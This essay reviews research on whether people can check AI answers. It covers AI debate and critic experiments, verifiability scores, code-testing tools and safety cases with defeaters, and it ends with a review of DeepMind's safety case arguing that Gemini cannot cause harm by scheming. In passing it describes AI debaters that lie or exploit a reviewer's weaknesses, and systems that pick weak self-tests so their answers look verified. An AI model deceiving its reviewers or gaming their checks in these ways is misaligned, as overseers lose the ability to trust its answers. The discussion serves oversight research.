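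The newest trial is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

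In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy. The rise probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started below chance and would probably have gained several points if everyone had just guessed again. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups (about 320 people), accuracy was 48% before the debate and 59% after, which is better evidence of a real but modest benefit. The consultancy group had only about 80 people, so its lower final score could be due to chance.

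When AI models reviewed the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant.

### How often the truth wins

With human reviewers and AI debaters, the right side won 88% of the time in Khan's experiment, 70% in Rahman's and 59% in Carro's, which suggests that refuting a lie is not always easier than telling one. The reviewers and subjects differed, so the decline has several possible causes. One is that Khan's reviewers could see which quotations were genuine, while Carro's had only the debaters' arguments. Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the reviewer would have no way to find out.

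Right answers do seem to have some advantage in debate. Kenton and colleagues found that every model they tested was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. But unlike Khan and colleagues, they didn't find that this advantage clearly grew as debaters became more persuasive.

A refutation can fail because the reviewer doesn't follow it. In 38% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael's human debates, the reviewer had missed a clear argument from the honest side. A dishonest debater can also make the flaw hard for anyone to find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which the opponent can do no better than guess which step is false. Bob would then be sure that Alice's total was wrong but unable to say which half contained the error. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) says compelling lies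 are likely to be a particular danger in questions such as which immigration policy is better, where no final step settles them. Even when a final step exists, the reviewer may get it wrong, so the guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

A critic can also miss the same errors as the model. If two copies of a model both treated one normal troponin on arrival as ruling out a heart attack, neither would advise the doctor to repeat the test. The debate experiments mostly can't detect this problem, because the researchers always assigned the right answer to one of the debaters. In practice, neither debater might propose the right answer, just as GPT-4's list in the radiology experiment left out the eye melanoma.

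Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let critics agree or disagree with an answer. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as the reviewer. In three pairs, the reviewer accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic than with consultancy and rejected right answers about as often, so it was better at telling them apart. A single critique without rebuttals achieved nearly all of this improvement. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it didn't help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic that knows no more than the reviewer can add little.

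Finally, a persuasive critic can talk a reviewer out of a right answer. In Rahman's experiment, when a consultant argued for a wrong answer to someone who had started out right, it changed their mind 51% of the time. Training may make this worse. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training debaters to win over a weaker AI reviewer improved accuracy in maths but also taught them to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. But in another, debate training led to less exploitation of flaws in the reward than ordinary training on an AI's feedback did.

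If the critic must always oppose the AI's answer, this risk grows as the answers improve. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer picks the right side in 88% of debates, whether or not the AI is right. Out of 1,000 answers, the AI would lose 114 debates in which it was right and 44 in which it was wrong. Its answer would be right in 72% of the debates it lost, and a reviewer who always sided with the debate's winner would be less accurate than one who accepted every answer. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, avoids many of these false alarms.

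The reviewer also has to test the critic's claims. In the two pairs where critics didn't help, Elasky and colleagues found that the reviewing model checked the answer far less often when a critic was involved. It summarized the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it.

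## How much depends on whether the reviewer can check?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, a critic's objection, like any other explanation, is useful only if the reviewer can find out whether it is true. They count decisions as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

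Fok and Weld sorted the results of earlier experiments covering 29 tasks. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld knew the experiments' results when they classified the tasks. In one of the five successes, Bowman's study of people chatting with an unreliable model, participants may have done well just by deferring to the model on whatever they didn't know. Experiments that vary how hard an answer is to check are better evidence.

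### Mazes and predictions about people

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but following one takes seconds. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, no matter how the AI found it. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of computer science problems called NP-complete. One such problem is coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no two connected points match. Finding such a coloring can take exponentially long, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

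When checking is this reliable, even an AI that is worse at mazes than the reviewer can help her. Suppose she solves 80% of mazes alone and the AI solves 60%. Out of 100 mazes, she accepts the AI's 60 correct paths and tries the other 40 herself. If those 40 are no harder for her than the rest, she solves 32 of them, for a total of 92.

But a path that crosses a wall, though a bad explanation, doesn't show that the AI's answer is wrong. There may be another way through, and the reviewer has to solve the maze herself to find out. A small change to the question can also make the path much less useful. If the AI has to pick which of three exits is closest, a path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. The reviewer could then compare the lengths, but she would have to trust that the AI hadn't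 missed a shorter route.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and explains that his age and two earlier convictions counted most. A judge can confirm both, but people with the same age and record behave differently from one another. The outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether he finds work, so no explanation could let the judge verify the prediction.

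Two explanations can have the same format even if only one lets the reviewer check the answer. If an AI highlights the words "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reviewer can confirm where he was born by reading them. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, the AI highlights a film reviewer's praise for the special effects and concludes that the review is positive. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible.

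An explanation that doesn't let a reviewer verify an answer may still help her spot a bad one. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a radiologist should be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely improves decisions. AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so the highlighted evidence looks fine. They also sometimes give right answers for bad reasons, which can lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer.

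### When checking is cheaper than solving

Even when a check exists, people may not bother with it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, this means that a reviewer checks when

*q* × *B* > *k*

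where *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* is the benefit of catching the error and *k* is the cost of checking. An explanation can reduce over-reliance by lowering *k*.

Five online studies tested this on 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall somewhere.

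In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. General wariness would have made them less accurate, because the AI was right four times out of five, so they must have been using the path to tell right answers from wrong ones.

People who got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") had to trace each step on the maze themselves, and they over-relied on the AI about as much as people who saw no explanation. The written and drawn paths contained the same information, so the difference came from the effort needed to use it.

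The researchers then tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, which shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong. But software that can mark the error this way has already found it, and could have rejected the answer without a reviewer.

People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. By the formula, checking an AI that is wrong 20% of the time is worth at most 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Checking is worth less as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, checking would be worth at most half a cent even at the higher rate, so a sensible participant would stop unless it took almost no effort. In medicine, the benefit of being right, *B*, can be a life,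 which justifies a lot of checking, but a doctor who hasn't seen an error in months may not feel that checking is worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account explains why Bansal's justifications didn't reduce over-reliance. People could easily judge the sentiment of a review without help, and checking an argument about an LSAT question took about as much work as answering the question. This may explain why the justifications didn't help, but not why they made people accept more wrong answers on the LSAT. A fluent argument can be persuasive as well as hard to check, whereas a list of directions through a maze is only hard to check.

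The mazes were also unusually favorable to explanations, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw and anyone can recognize a wall. Chest X-rays are a harder test. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, designed an aid specifically to help doctors verify the AI's diagnosis. Next to the diagnosis, it showed four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that condition, so that the doctor could compare them with the patient's. Sixty-nine physicians each diagnosed 12 X-rays, and the AI was correct on two-thirds of the images.

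| What physicians saw | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and highlighted regions | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples didn't help physicians catch errors at all, and the five-point gain when the AI was right could easily be chance. But like the physicians in Xu's study, these physicians had low accuracy to begin with, so bad advice couldn't reduce it much. The design also has an obvious weakness, which is that all four examples showed the condition the AI had named. A doctor can see that her patient's X-ray resembles them, but not whether it resembles another condition more. To verify the diagnosis, she would need examples of the alternatives, much as the maze solver needs paths to all three exits.

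### A score for exposing errors

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to measure verifiability directly. A reader judges whether an answer is right, first from the question and answer alone and then with the model's justification. The researchers sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the average of the four groups' rates of correct second judgments.

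The table shows what two unhelpful strategies would score.

| Answer | First judgment | Reader who accepts everything | Reader who ignores the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Mistaken | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Mistaken | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Correct | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Weighting correct and incorrect answers equally keeps a model's accuracy from inflating its readers' scores. Someone who accepts every answer unread scores 0.5, the same as someone who flips a coin, however accurate the model is. A justification raises a reader's score only if it corrects more mistaken judgments than it introduces.

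For most of the study, the readers were language models. Zhu and colleagues used them to follow two small open models through training, and concluded that training made the models more accurate but did not consistently make their justifications more verifiable. For example, preference training, which teaches a model to produce responses people prefer, raised one model's accuracy on grade-school math from 66% to 82%, while the verifiability of its justifications fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

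Across the two models and four sets of questions, preference training made readers better at recognizing right answers, by six or seven percentage points on average, and worse at recognizing wrong ones, by about four. Both changes occurred in all eight comparisons. Readers had become more willing to accept answers, as people judging moles did when they were given justifications. But training as a whole helped more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Verifiability was higher at the end than at the start in all eight comparisons, mostly because of a stage before preference training in which the models learned to imitate good answers.

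More accurate models tended to score lower for verifiability, sometimes by a wide margin. DeepSeek-V3 got 96% of the grade-school problems right but scored only 0.57, compared with 0.79 for a small model that got 88% right. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, its justifications led readers to catch only 7% of the errors they had missed at first. Worse, readers stuck with only 26% of their correct rejections after reading the justifications.

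The method may explain some of this. Readers could reason step by step when they judged the answer alone, but not when they saw the justification, so they may have abandoned correct rejections partly because they had less chance to think. The errors a strong model still makes are also likely to be subtle. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% of a set of competition math problems right and had the highest verifiability of the seven models on them.

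Fok and Weld get more direct support from the finding that outside information helped more than rewording. Rewriting grade-school math justifications as numbered steps, in more precise language or more concisely made them less verifiable for all three models tested. Pointing out where an answer disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem raised math scores by 0.02 to 0.08, but didn't reliably help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and inserted notes about any that were false or unverifiable, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. However, a reader who sees a note that a claim is false may just be deferring to the stronger model, so this isn't quite the same as helping her check.

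Stating confidence more carefully failed because the models' confidence often didn't indicate which answers were wrong. In most cases, hedging every answer worked at least as well as hedging only those with the lowest confidence.

In the small human part of the study, nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition math problems, half of them wrong. They were correct 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is only four judgments out of 152, so it doesn't show that justifications did harm, but it does suggest that they added little for students who could work out the problems themselves. A worked solution is most useful to a reader who can follow it but couldn't have produced it. The model readers were right only 55% of the time when they judged the answer alone without reasoning, and 85% of the time with a justification.

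### Evidence one click away

Factual claims are harder to check than mazes but easier than predictions about people. A reviewer can't confirm them by logic alone, but she can look at documents. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how people use documents alongside two kinds of explanation.

In one study, 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on without leaving the page. One group saw nothing else, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents.

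One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it takes to build. The AI judged it false, and the explanation quoted a passage from the documents, according to which a windmill at a good site could pay back that energy "in three years or less". A participant could open the document and look for the passage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
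| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict, and their calculated d′ values are almost identical. These values are also higher than most of those in the experiments described so far. Access to the documents is a plausible reason, since participants reported using them in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much difference they made.

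Here, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim's experiment on sources, by comparison, people clicked a link in only 22–28% of cases. Warren and colleagues suggest that showing the documents on the same page made checking easier, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

The explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that read explanations. Opening fewer documents did them no harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and made the relevant passage easier to find. An explanation that quoted selectively would be more likely to mislead someone who had stopped opening the documents. People who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less, and they may be the ones who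 most need to check.

Some participants, who couldn't see where the documents came from, treated statistics as a sign of a reliable source. A reviewer who checks an answer against a document still has to decide whether to trust the document.

### Running the code

A computer program is the clearest case of an answer a reviewer can check, because she can run it. A test gives the program an input and specifies the correct output. If the program produces a different output, it is wrong, so a test is a falsifying condition that a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second.

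Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, studied how the effort of running code affects reviewers. Seventeen programmers, mostly students, each got five AI-written solutions to each of two problems, and all of them could run the code. Eight used an editor that also displayed the value of every variable, line by line, and updated the values after each change. The other nine had to press a button to run the code and add commands to print any values they wanted to see.

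One problem was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five solutions was correct. Several mishandled ties, which a short test would reveal. In the string "agtc", the pairs "ag", "gt" and "tc" each occur once, so the answer should be "ag". A program that returns the last tied pair would give "tc".

Three of the nine programmers without the live display accepted a solution with this flaw. One never ran the code, and the other two ran only one solution and didn't notice the tie. One of those two said they had relied on "reading the comments on what it was doing". The chosen solution began with a comment that justified it in prose by stating that it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code didn't do so. Five of the eight programmers with the live display found the problem by seeing in the values that two pairs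 had the same count.

On the other problem, which involved a table of data about dogs, three programmers without the live display ran out of time before working out which solutions were right. The researchers count this as under-reliance, though running out of time isn't quite the same as rejecting a right answer. All six failures in the study therefore occurred without the live display. With so few people, the difference wasn't statistically significant on either problem (p = 0.206 for each), but it fits the maze results, where everyone also had the same information but some had to do more work to use it.

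In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) had the AI propose the tests. Their system, TiCoder, writes several candidate programs and several tests, then asks the user about a test before showing any code. In one example, the user wants a function that recognizes lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. The user answers no, because she wants exactly two groups of letters, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string.

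TiCoder chooses the test that best divides the candidates. If *P* programs pass a test and *F* fail it, the test's score is the smaller number divided by the larger:

score = min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*)

With ten candidates, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1 and eliminates five candidates whatever the user answers. A test that nine pass and one fails scores 0.11 and will probably eliminate only one. A test that every candidate passes scores zero because it can't help the user choose among them, although it might still be worth running on the finished program.

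In a study, 15 programmers were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly when they used TiCoder than when they used an ordinary coding assistant, and they found the work less demanding. Some of the benefit may have come from TiCoder removing bad programs before anyone had to judge them. The researchers also simulated a user who always answered TiCoder's questions correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems solved by the AI's top suggestion rose by about 46 percentage points, averaged over four models and two sets of problems.

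Real users don't always know the right output. The programmer in the example knows what she wants, so she can say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, but a nurse reviewing a program that calculates drug doses might not know whether 1,500 units is right for a given patient. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when users can't judge the tests.

Neither study randomly assigned people to tests or prose explanations, so the comparison between the two is indirect. The closest thing to a prose condition in the earlier experiments is CriticGPT, whose written critiques helped people find bugs but also described bugs that didn't exist. A critique and a test can work together. For example, the objection that "/safedir-old" would get past a file check is prose, but it gives the programmer a specific input to run, and running it would show whether the bug is real.

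A reviewer who runs the code can still miss errors by choosing the wrong tests. Wen's programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the few tests reviewers thought to try.

### Should verification replace explanation?

If explanations help only when they let people check, developers might do better to provide checks instead of explanations. Afroogh and colleagues come close to this position. They prefer verification to explanation, but would continue research into how models work, to help developers. For verification, qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify how well it performs. People would then rely on the system because it performs consistently and they can verify its outputs. Patients rely on many drugs in this way, without any explanation of how the drugs work.

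However, certifying a system is different from checking an answer. A certificate might show that the chest-pain system is right 90% of the time, which would help the doctor decide how readily to accept its answers in general but wouldn't help her identify the one in ten that is wrong.

A more detailed certificate could do some of both. Fok and Weld describe a system that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses cases. A reviewer who knows this can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones. Similarly, they note that photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it tends to fail. With this kind of knowledge, a reviewer can tell reliable types of case from unreliable ones, but not right answers from wrong ones within a type.

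The main objection to relying on verification is that many judgments can't be checked before someone has to act. Fok and Weld draw on work by psychologists who study groups and distinguish problems with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgment. One member can demonstrate an answer to the others only if the group agrees on the rules of reasoning and has enough information to settle the question. Those who couldn't solve the problem must also be able to recognize the solution, and the person who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to show them. Mathematics often meets these conditions, but sentencing, hiring and much of medicine often don't.

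This is a good reply to anyone who thinks checks could replace judgment everywhere, but it doesn't show that justifications are a good substitute for checks. If a judge can't verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a fluent argument for it won't make it verifiable, and may make her surer than she should be. She can still check some of the facts behind it, such as whether the two convictions are really his. If they aren't, she has a reason to stop relying on the prediction, even though it could still turn out to be true.

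Late checks can also be useful if the decision is reversible. The doctor can't verify "muscular" when she first reads it, but she can keep the patient for three hours and repeat the troponin test. The judge has no such check, because if she jails the defendant on the system's prediction that he will reoffend, nobody will find out what he would have done if she had released him.

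## What makes a stated failure condition a real test?

A reviewer can carry out a test correctly and still learn almost nothing from it. Suppose the chest-pain system had written, "If troponin is raised five minutes from now, this answer is wrong." The doctor could easily check this, and a raised level would be strong evidence that the pain wasn't muscular. But the man's first sample was normal and troponin takes hours to rise, so the second sample would almost certainly be normal too, even if he were having a heart attack.

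The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her theory of evidence on severity, which is how likely a test is to expose an error if there is one. In her view, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe. She doesn't assign probabilities to claims, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home more or less has to, and can use Bayes' rule to do it.

### What a passed test is worth

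Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right, and the reviewer can run either a strong test or a weak one. The strong test flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The weak test flags 5% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. If the strong test raises no flag, the probability that the answer is right becomes

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.76 ≈ 95%

The table shows what happens with 1,000 such answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

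| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 of 800 | 8 of 800 |
| Chance the answer is right if there is no flag | 95% | 81% |
| Chance the answer is right if there is a flag | 33% | 44% |

Passing the weak test raises the probability that an answer is correct by less than one percentage point, and 190 of the 200 wrong answers would pass it. A reviewer who trusted a pass on the weak test as much as a pass on the strong one would be overconfident by 14 percentage points.

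A flag from the weak test is nearly as good evidence that an answer is wrong as a flag from the strong test, but the weak test flags only 18 answers in 1,000. The reviewer therefore can't judge a test by how strongly a failure would count against the answer. Suppose no right answer meets a condition and 1% of wrong answers do. Meeting it proves the answer wrong, so logically it is a perfect falsifying condition. Yet when an answer doesn't meet it, the probability that the answer is right rises only from 80% to 80.2%.

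Each additional weak test helps only a little. An answer that passed ten independent weak tests would be about 86% likely to be right, still well below the likelihood after passing one strong test.

Even the strong test doesn't prove that a flagged answer is wrong, because a third of the answers it flags are right. Someone who rejected every flagged answer and accepted the rest would be correct 88% of the time, compared with 80% for accepting everything. Investigating the flagged answers further would improve that result.

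### When the system chooses its own test

The doctor sees which test the explanation names but usually doesn't know how often that test catches errors. If developers trained a system on whether reviewers accept its answers, they would reward it for naming tests that its answers pass. Naming a test might make an answer look honest, and choosing a weak one would keep reviewers from discovering that the answer was wrong. This could happen without anyone intending it, and every condition the system named could still be true.

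The system may also already have the result when it states the condition. An answer can't fail the test "If the first ECG had shown ST elevation, this answer would be wrong" when the chart already shows that the first ECG was normal.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) analysed a similar problem with explanations of automated decisions about loans, jobs and bail. A company that builds a skin-cancer tool with doctors wants its explanations to be helpful, but a bank that has refused someone a loan would rather give her an explanation she can't contest.

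The bank can choose among many explanations. Bordt and colleagues used a standard credit dataset with 20 features per person and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual, with no principled way to choose among them. The bank can also choose the model. When two models made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. If an outside examiner can query the system, the researchers advise her to ignore the bank's explanations and run tests she has designed herself.

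A system that names falsifying conditions also has many to choose from, but a reviewer can more easily tell when it has chosen badly. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation, so nobody can show that the bank picked the wrong one. But a reviewer can test falsifying conditions by counting how many wrong answers they catch.

One remedy is to have someone other than the AI choose the failure condition. A hospital does this when it orders a second troponin test for everyone with chest pain, instead of letting the system choose the test. But a standard protocol covers only the errors its writers foresaw, and an outsider may know too little to think of a good test for an unusual answer.

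One way to make a stated failure condition a real test is to fix it before anyone knows the answer. A hospital could have its diagnostic system state what would rule out each possible diagnosis before it reads the patient's chart. This would stop the system from choosing tests it already knows its diagnosis will pass. But it could still propose weak tests for every diagnosis, and conditions written without the chart may miss something specific to the patient.

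Keeping records is probably the most informative remedy. Among 20 wrong answers, the strong test should catch about 16 and the weak one about one, so even a short record would be enough to tell them apart. But collecting 20 wrong answers takes 100 cases if the system is right 80% of the time, and 2,000 if it is right 99% of the time. Reviewers would also have to follow up the answers that passed, because if the hospital rechecked only flagged patients, it would never find the wrong answers the test had missed.

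Developers could speed this up by planting known errors, as OpenAI did with bugs when training CriticGPT, although planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Records might also improve the stated failure conditions. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone explaining a decision has a reason to be truthful if she expects to deal with the same people again and they can test the explanation. Neither is true when a bank explains a single refusal to an applicant.

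### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Safety engineers have more experience with stated failure conditions than AI researchers do. Before a railway or an aircraft enters service, its developers may have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are justifications, often very long, and critics say they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

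Their standard example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet in 2004–05. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) found that competent work on that safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. He blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod, which had flown successfully for 30 years, was "safe anyway" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The safety case had become paperwork, and in a later speech Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" and recalled his recommendation to rename safety cases "Risk Cases".

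Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made similar criticisms, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the main problems she identifies. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this objection credible, although they think some other objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the cases only at the end of development.

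### Arguing by eliminating doubts

One response is to collect reasons why the argument might fail, which are called defeaters, and try to eliminate them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed using this method to decide how much confidence a safety case deserves. It became known as *eliminative argumentation*. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as an "absence of doubt" that grows as engineers eliminate defeaters. He keeps Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters and adds *undermining* ones, reasons to think the evidence itself is wrong.

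Suppose a hospital wants to claim that it can safely send patients home when the system classifies their pain as muscular. Its evidence is a trial on 500 past patients in which the system missed no heart attacks. The safety team lists one defeater of each kind.

| Defeater | Kind | What the team finds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system calls early heart attacks muscular when the first tests are normal | Rebutting | It misses 3 of 20 such patients in a new trial | Confirmed |
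| Some patients in the original trial had heart attacks that the records don't show | Undermining | Records from other hospitals show none | Eliminated |
| The original trial included too few heart attacks to reveal a dangerous miss rate | Undercutting | Only ten of the 500 patients had one | Open |

The confirmed defeater shows that the claim is false as it stands. The hospital could require a second troponin test before anyone goes home, then make a new claim about the system and the test together. That claim would need its own list of defeaters, including the possibility that a busy department skips the second test.

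The unresolved objection is that the original trial was a weak test. A system that missed 5% of heart attacks would still have a 60% chance of catching all ten in the trial. With 60 heart attacks, its chance of catching them all would be only about 5%. A justification could accurately cite 500 patients with no misses, which sounds like a lot of evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the positive argument for safety and adds a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that argument. It also encourages *counter-cases*, which are full arguments that the safety case may be inadequate. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) explains how engineers can develop a defeater into a small argument that either confirms or refutes the doubt. If the doubt is refuted, engineers keep the argument on file for later assessors. Eliminative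 argumentation makes the whole case negative by trying to refute every reason why the main claim could be false.

### What engineers get from listing defeaters

Some engineers report large benefits from using defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases and similar arguments, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One of the 12 had written safety cases for several releases of a product before trying the method. The team then found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* suggests that the method might work because confirmation bias then helps the engineer find problems. An engineer who has to argue that the system is unsafe will look for evidence that it is.

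These accounts are encouraging, but they have no comparison group. A team that spent the same time rereading its safety case in the ordinary way might also have found problems.

The people interviewed also described difficulties. They didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters. And because an engineer can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, a team could fill a safety case with doubts it had already answered. Those doubts would be weak tests, but they might still raise readers' confidence for no good reason.

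In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) describe "defeater hacking", in which a developer deliberately leaves out serious defeaters, misclassifies them or concentrates on minor ones to make the case look robust. They also found published defeaters that were too vague to use and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form that records who found the defeater, what triggers it, how serious it is and what risk remains after any fix.

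One completed card concerns a drone that must avoid other aircraft. In glare or partial cloud, the drone's sensors can disagree, and its software then switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card records that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, which gives an engineer something to work with. But a developer who wants to hide a serious problem can fill in cards for trivial ones instead, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of this "defeater hacking" remains.

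Language models can now write defeaters in bulk, which makes their quality harder to control. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 of them, written for safety arguments about a car's adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers had scored each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or didn't follow the instructions, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. These scores would filter out vague defeaters such as "Unless it doesn't work." They don't measure severity, because a specific and reasonable doubt may still have little chance of exposing a flaw.

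### Defeaters in safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0 on an argument that a model cannot make cyberattacks much worse. They recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters with the explicit aim of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

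They also calculated how much confidence each part of such an argument needs. One small fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgments about future events. If a defeater left even 5% doubt about one part, the other six would have to be certain for confidence in the fragment to reach 95%.

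The most detailed test so far is an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it has since replaced. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and evaluations suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these. DeepMind listed some defeaters of its own, which is more than most developers do.

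*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the results of a review that took six people, led by Stephen Barrett, about four person-months. Part of DeepMind's argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two accidents, neither of which required stealth, as rebutting defeaters, meaning evidence against the claim. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

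CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, but not how often it would miss a deliberate one.

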